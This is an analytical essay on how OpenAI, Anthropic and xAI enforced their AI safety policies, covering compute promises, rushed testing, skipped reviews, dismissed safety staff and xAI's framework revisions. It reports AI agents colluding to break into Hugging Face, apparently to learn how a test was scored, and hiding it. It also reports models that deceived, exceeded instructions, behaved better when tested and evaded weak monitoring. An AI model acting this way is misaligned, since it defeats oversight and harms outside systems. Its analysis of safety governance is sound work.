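An auditor who compared every version of a company's policy would still not know what the company did. An unusual amount of evidence about OpenAI's conduct is public because senior people resigned with complaints and others later testified under oath. Their accounts cover the computing power promised for safety research, the time allowed for testing, and the reviews required before a model's release.

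### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. To show that it was serious, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but it disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

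Most of what we know about the intervening months comes from unnamed sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team's regular budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, never came close to 20%. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

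Leike said part of this on the record when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). The leadership signal here was the refusal of requests for computing power, which Leike took as evidence of the company's priorities.

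OpenAI was writing about safety more than before in the months when, by these accounts, its safety researchers could not get chips. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted "safe" and related words in articles on OpenAI's website, and found 64 in 2022, 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. These are raw counts, so some of the rise may only mean that OpenAI published more.

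OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI later said it was still keeping the 20% commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company, not just one team. This reading is strained because the announcement introduced the team and the computing power in the same sentence, but the wording does not rule it out.

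One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That is a clear breach if OpenAI promised 20% every year, and a large shortfall if it promised 5%. But if OpenAI could leave most of the computing until the fourth year, it was roughly on schedule when it disbanded the team, and the promise was almost impossible to break before 2027.

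A shortage of chips does not fully excuse OpenAI's refusals of this team's requests. OpenAI needed chips for its products too, but it had promised the team a share of those it already had, and such a promise means little if it applies only when nobody else wants them. It matters more whether executives treated this team worse than others, but there is no public record of how often they refused other teams' requests.

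Office politics may also have affected the team's access to computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of them said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's computing power depended more on Sutskever's influence than on the pledge.

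### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's White House commitments included testing new models before release. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the company's first major opportunity to apply the safety framework it had written for this testing. Testers had one week to evaluate the model, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished.

Three unnamed people told the Post that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were upset less about the model than about seeing new rules treated as an afterthought.

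A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed", and that top executives fully supported his team. In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

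This plan is better than the party makes it seem, but it would have worked only if a week was long enough for the team to find a problem and for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to understand the results. The team had warned the group that it would have little time to analyse them.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI also says, in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. That statement and the account of the disputed week can both be true, since the outside testers worked on the model at different stages of training and the disputed week came at the end.

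None of the people the Post quoted said that OpenAI had skipped a required test, and the framework set no minimum number of days for testing. An outsider who checked only whether the tests finished before release would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI may have rushed safety work at other times too. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, said publicly that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

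Competition could explain the fixed date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference, although nobody in the Post's report gave that as the reason. The model may also have been late. The preparedness team had planned to start "the moment we have the model", so any delay in training would have shortened the testing time unless someone moved the launch, which only the company's leaders could do.

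In April 2025, less than a year after Held's assurance, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers, in some cases from months to days. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* linked the cuts to intense competition. It also noted that twelve former employees had just asked a court to hear their argument that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety.

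OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, some of which might now take a night instead of a month. It is less convincing for tests in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model by hand. A short testing period also leaves little time to act on a bad result. To judge the reply, an outsider would need to know how many hours experts spent testing each model, since the testing period could shrink because tests ran faster or because testing was less thorough.

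### A review that either happened or did not

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. This requirement left much less room for interpretation than a promise of 20% of computing power or of rigorous testing.

Much of the public evidence about it comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Witnesses testified under oath, but the court never decided whether they were right about the safety reviews. PBS reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, and Musk said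 he would appeal. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* recorded that the judge had warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

The clearest breach was in India. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that GPT-4 was released there before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the risk from that release was small. Poor coordination might explain the failure, because Microsoft released the model, but vague wording can't. Nobody has shown that Altman encouraged the breach. The directors complained that he had not been forthcoming with them about a breach of the safety board's rules, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on more than 90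 interviews.

Altman's own words matter more in the dispute over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported on a recorded deposition in which Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, and she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model through the board anyway.

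If Murati is right, the chief executive signalled that a required review was unnecessary, but it still took place. This counts against the strong claim that leadership signals determine enforcement. It offers little reassurance about the rule, though, which was followed because one senior executive doubted what she had heard and had the standing to check, whereas a junior product manager might have taken the chief executive's word.

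Other people's accounts of the same story add little independent evidence. Sutskever included it in a 52-page memo about Altman that he wrote for the board in 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, he said that the screenshots in that part of the memo had all come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

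Some accounts also contradict that of Murati, who is the better source because she took part in the conversations. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, and asked an expert on nonprofits to comment on that assumption. Sarkari Forms reported that Tasha McCauley, a former director, connected Altman's statement with a launch in India, which may conflate two incidents.

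Murati is not a disinterested witness, since she now runs a competitor to OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), so a simple grudge does not explain her account well. OpenAI argued that Musk's suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. That is a good reason to be wary of his lawyers' version of events, but it does not affect whether Murati was telling the truth.

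Murati's record also makes it hard to sort executives into those who respect safety rules and those who don't. Kahn's sources said she took part in refusing chips to the Superalignment team, and she knew weeks ahead how little time there would be to test GPT-4o. Yet she insisted on the GPT-4 Turbo review after her boss told her it wasn't needed. One possible reason is that the review was a definite step, so someone could later prove she had missed it.

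### The directors who fired Altman

When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, they said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their work.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2026) reported that she later testified about his lack of candour and resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. She testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. It is unclear whether any rule required Altman to notify the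 directors.

McCauley came closest to describing a leadership signal. She testified that the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. The factory studies would predict this kind of effect, but she was passing on what others had told the board, and she did not connect it to any particular safety test.

The safety board's reviews may not have been very demanding in any case. According to a live blog by Lopatto (2026), Toner said in her deposition that there was no clear-cut way to test the safety of AI models, and she compared building them to alchemy. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

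Sutskever's deposition shows how hard it was for the board to act. He sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but didn't think it was feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". This fits Westphal and Zajac's finding that companies more often fail to carry out announced programmes when their top executives have power over the board. Sutskever also criticised his own side, calling the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

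OpenAI disputes that the board fired Altman over safety. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 it published a summary that attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The directors' own statement did not mention safety either, so the firing is better evidence that they could not rely on what Altman told them than that he opposed safety reviews. But a breakdown of trust still affects safety, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's account cannot tell whether the reviews are taking place. According to Tech Brew, the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

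## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings, the Hugging Face break-in and a release that was stopped

Critics said that OpenAI rushed its safety work from 2023 to 2025, but they could not cite an attack on another company as a result. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Executives had received written warnings months earlier about how OpenAI monitored such tests. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, and the man who oversaw its launch safety reports had resigned. But OpenAI had also cancelled the release of a model that did badly in the company's own tests.

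### A warning by email

Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

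The headline is slightly unfair, since the two employees did get an answer. But they could learn more from that answer than from silence, because it showed them which took priority when a safety concern threatened a release date. According to the factory studies, workers learn what their leaders care about from choices like this. The emails predate the break-in, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. Only the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word.

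However, the executives may not have broken any written rule. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. The company had not yet given any model that rating, so the rule probably did not apply. If so, the employees were asking for a precaution that the policy did not yet require, and the exchange is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether it enforced its rules.

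Other staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some of them with top leaders and the board, five people told Reuters. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of unrelated projects.

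OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. These older complaints were mostly about spies and thieves getting in, whereas the two emails were about models that nobody was watching closely enough. The complaints and the emails share only the impression that executives would not slow down for security.

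### The break-in, and whether monitoring would have prevented it

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined OpenAI's records of the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they had done that summer.

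Some evidence supports the employees' complaint about monitoring. When METR and Redwood began to probe OpenAI's monitoring system, they found that it did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. Training runs differ from tests, but both involve capable agents working inside the company before release.

Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, says the company strengthened its safeguards after the break-in, but they soon failed again, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Hundreds of agents working at once could do a lot in that time.

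The design of the test may also have contributed. Agents had to hack into programs, but METR estimated that 30% to 40% of those programs could not be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around it. Even an executive who cared deeply about safety could have missed this design mistake.

### Who was in charge of security

Responsibility for safety and security moved between several people in 2026, so it is hard to say whose attitude staff were responding to. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving by 12 July amid a larger leadership shake-up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team came out the same month. By late August, Greg Brockman was running the company day to day while Altman remained chief executive,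 according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing The Verge.

Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, took charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person cited in a report carried by AsiaOne. If so, the move took substantial capacity away from production work, and staff could hardly have missed it. Putting a product executive in charge could help, since engineers already do what he asks, but it also means that one person has to decide when a product launch conflicts with a security fix.

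On 9 September Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He also joined the committee that has final approval over safety decisions. By late September Saachi Jain was speaking for the company as its head of safety systems.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It later told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

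The three said these were pretexts. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Her account explains why she had access but does not settle whether she should have used it.

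In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. An unnamed research leader replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the firings.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real rule about sensitive information and still choose to enforce it against people who annoy its leaders. To judge whether OpenAI did this, an outsider would need to know how it responded when staff with no interest in safety broke the same rule. Other employees had also complained for years about how loosely OpenAI handled information. This complicates the critics' account, because a company that took those complaints seriously would start to punish people for mishandling information.

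The dismissals' effect on remaining staff depends less on the true reason for them than on what staff believe it was. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was to expect the same if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. If many of them believe this, OpenAI will hear about fewer problems, as happened on hospital wards where nurses did not feel safe admitting mistakes. Good written reasons for the dismissals would have reduced that risk.

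### Robinson's case against trial and error

Two days after the firings, Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches. There is no known connection between his resignation and the firings.

OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objected that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting larger as the systems became more capable. The method worked for early chatbots because a bad answer harmed few people and engineers could correct the next version, but it is much less suited to agents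 that can break into other companies.

He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. He also thought companies should learn how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build much stronger ones.

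One reply to the first part of this argument is that airlines also learned from failure, becoming safe partly by investigating crashes, and that their engineers understood aircraft much better than anyone understands a frontier model. Extra layers of protection would help when an alarm fails to stop a training run, but they would do less about a model that behaves well only during tests. Robinson's second proposal therefore matters more, though nobody yet knows how to carry it out.

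Robinson is unusually well placed to explain weak enforcement. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture, not a missing rule. This is evidence against vague wording as the main explanation, although people who draft a policy may be slow to blame the text. He said colleagues were always sprinting to the next launch and rarely had a chance to consider large changes. Executives set that pace, so his complaint is partly about leadership. But he concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies, which suggests he did not expect better signals from the top to be enough.

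OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September, five days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Jain said that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions.

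This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. "Quite" suggests that the model came fairly close, and there is no obvious line between a tolerable amount of deception and too much. Executives determined to ship it could probably have argued that it passed. In the disputes over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the models and defended its reading of the rules afterwards.

The decision was also less expensive than it might look, because OpenAI had plenty of other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement. The main improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be its ability to handle tasks without human help, and a model that uses apps without permission is hard to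 sell for that purpose. The safety concern was therefore also a concern about product quality, the kind that the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues found easiest to press.

OpenAI took other costly steps. The News International reported that it was pausing training around the time Robinson resigned, though the cost depends on how long the pause lasts and which models it affects. OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is close to what the two employees had asked for, and it requires expensive extra computing.

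### Changed leadership, outside pressure or a working policy

Altman was chief executive both when the two employees sent their emails and when OpenAI shelved the model, so a change of chief executive cannot explain why the company put the release date first in one case and the safety concern first in the other. Changes lower down might explain it. Between the break-in and the shelving, OpenAI got a new head of safety systems and a new director with a strong interest in safety, but there is no public account of who made the decision to shelve the model or whether anyone argued against it.

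Outside pressure is easier to document. In July, after the attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. On 12 September Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, and another attack by one of its models would have looked bad to investors. In November California sued the company over the break-in.

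Pressure of this kind would have worked through the executives, as General Motors' pressure did at Cruise, because someone still had to cancel the launch. An executive who asks for speed in the spring and caution in September may be responding to different risks, without any change in character. In that case, leadership signals did affect enforcement, but something outside the company changed the signals.

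The third possibility is that the policy worked. OpenAI had a standard, its staff tested the model against it, and the model failed. Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", which goes further than a rule that applies mainly at release. But OpenAI also had tests and a framework before July. If the policy is what changed, OpenAI changed it after an accident, which is the trial and error that Robinson described.

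If the policy works, OpenAI should keep stopping models that fail once public attention fades, even when it has nothing else new to sell. If outside pressure was the main reason the release was stopped, the standard should then become easier to meet. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that stricter requirements were slowing its launches. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests for deception and for exceeding instructions to judge whether the standard had stayed the same.

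### Break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other AI companies reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

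The leaders of these four companies have very different public attitudes to safety, but models from all four broke into real systems. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it put commercial growth first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarises an Axios article. The *AI Safety Index*, whose evidence stops a month before the Hugging Face attack, gave Anthropic the best grade of the four for governance and accountability, and Meta the worst.

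This weakens the claim that OpenAI's attack happened because its executives were dismissive. Whatever Anthropic's leaders believed about safety, their beliefs did not ensure that someone checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Companies had started giving hacking tasks to models that were good at hacking, and several had not isolated the tests properly. Inexperience and fast-improving models could explain that without any difference in attitude. Competition could also explain it, since it left all of the companies less time to check.

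But four disclosures from Anthropic do not show that it was more careless than Meta, because a company that looks hard for such incidents will find more of them and a candid one will disclose more. Nobody has published how many tests each company ran, so we cannot compare how often the tests went wrong. The incidents also differed in scale, since the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together.

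The comparison also leaves out that executives at OpenAI were warned about poor monitoring months in advance and put the release date first. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Anthropic, Google or Meta gave a similar warning, or what answer they got. If nobody did, those companies failed to notice a danger, while OpenAI was told of one and carried on. The break-ins at the other companies show that this kind of accident can happen without a dismissive executive, but not that the executives' reply at OpenAI made no difference.

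### The same complaint at two companies

In November, Axios reported on more than 20 interviews with people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff at both companies feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and they accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Some experts wanted to pause training, while others were convinced that people could stay in control of even much more capable systems.

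If leaders' public statements set the priorities inside a company, this complaint should have been rarer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called in a September essay for the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop better safeguards. Anthropic staff still made the complaint, which fits the competition explanation, because both companies face the same rivals. It also fits the idea that employees judge leaders by what the company does, since Anthropic, like OpenAI, kept developing more powerful models after the essay.

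The interviews are limited evidence because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the summary does not give the number of interviewees from each company. The disagreement may be about facts rather than values. An executive who believes a model is controllable will look reckless to a researcher who believes it isn't, even if they care equally about safety. They can't easily settle the question by testing the model, partly because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them.

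After Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei said the company would not speed up the training or release of models until it was confident enough that they were safe and that people could stay in control. He also promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. The people Axios interviewed said the most worrying models are ones that neither company has released, so outsiders have no launch date or system card to compare with that promise.

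## xAI: a chief executive openly sceptical of safety restrictions

According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), Elon Musk has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. He also runs xAI and has promoted its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted than its competitors. In early 2026, regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States began to act after Grok produced many sexualised pictures of real women and of people who looked like children. Musk's reported wishes match xAI's failures more closely than the chief executives' wishes match the failures at OpenAI or Anthropic, so if leadership signals determine enforcement anywhere, they should do so at xAI.

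### Warnings about AI, complaints about censorship

Some of Musk's objections to restrictions are public. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he was saying that fewer guardrails made Grok "maximally truth-seeking", and that xAI was offering an "Unhinged Mode". That August he posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, according to Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

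The evidence about what Musk told staff is second-hand. A person with knowledge of xAI told Gold, a CNN reporter, that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time, and that at a meeting shortly before the image scandal he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. xAI answered CNN's request for comment with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". A former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

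Musk's warnings and his complaints don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can fear that AI will escape human control and still think a chatbot should be free to swear. If that explained xAI's conduct, we would expect the company to have been lax about what Grok would say or draw but strict about its tests for catastrophic risks.

### A limit on lying, and a model that exceeded it

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework. The draft that xAI (2025) posted the following February had placeholders for thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and covered only models "not currently in development". xAI promised to update the draft within three months but took six. According to Gallagher, the update came six months after the deadline xAI had accepted in Seoul.

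In July 2025, before the update was ready, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

The draft framework did not cover Grok 4, which had begun training around September 2024, according to dates in xAI's later *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). But in Seoul xAI had also promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

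xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, more than a month after the release. The company's greatest concern was biology. The web version of Grok 4 scored 71% on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists average about 22%. xAI said it had added filters to block detailed help with biological weapons. However, the results were for the versions available in August, so outsiders still cannot tell what xAI had tested, or which filters were running, in July.

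On the same day, xAI published its finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which set two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Other promises had become weaker. In February, xAI had said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August, it said only that it "may" do so, if it decided this was warranted.

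Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that the company's new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general-purpose assistant. It did not mention the limit. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model is used as an agent, as xAI expected this one to be.

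xAI might have had a defence. Its February draft and a later version both allow that, for a particular type of release, the benefits may outweigh the risks on one benchmark. But it did not make that argument in the model card, and a limit that the company can set aside without mentioning it does not constrain much.

The rule set a numerical limit, so vague wording can't explain this failure. The limit concerned loss of control, so xAI was lax about more than swearing and nudity. An alternative explanation is that staff thought the test was poor. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. There is no public evidence that Musk knew about the score. In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, according to Gallagher. Staff may have worked to get it under the limit, or they may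 have been lucky.

Zhu counted the material changes in xAI's four revisions of its framework, none of which the company explained:

| New version | Weakened or removed | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

xAI wrote the December version to comply with California's new law. It kept both numerical limits and made the staff responsible for each risk carry out periodic audits. In the June version, xAI (2026) dropped both limits and now promises to judge whether each risk is "acceptable", with a margin of safety that it does not specify. It also dropped its promise to protect staff from retaliation if they report that the company is not following the framework.

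The June version makes some stronger promises. xAI now says it will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and will not release a model to the public without evaluating it first. But the new version gives no number to compare with the test result, so an outsider could no longer catch a case like Grok Code Fast 1.

### The images

xAI's framework deals with mass harm and loss of control, so it did not cover sexualised pictures. Other xAI rules did. The company's acceptable use policy prohibits "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. xAI had also said in its model cards that it trained Grok to refuse requests involving child sexual exploitation.

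xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the model answered 5% to 7% of requests that broke its safety policy, compared with 0% for Grok 4. Neither figure measures how an image editor handles photographs.

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. Anyone with an account could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of those that showed people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes 18-year-old adults.

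The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report the estimate in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and the estimate could both be true, because a sexualised image need not show a naked person.

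### What former staff said about the causes

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told them that for most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters mostly looked for known illegal images, so they would not automatically catch newly edited ones.

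xAI had also relaxed its own practices. It once told staff who labelled Grok's training data to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

In early December three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. None of them is known to have blamed Musk. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety.

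### How xAI and regulators responded

Musk's first public response was to blame users. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, according to Fortune (2026). This made abusers easier to identify, but critics said it amounted to charging for the abuse.

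The following week, X said it would stop Grok from creating pictures of real people in revealing clothes in places where such pictures are illegal. Some countries had already banned Grok, but the separate Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

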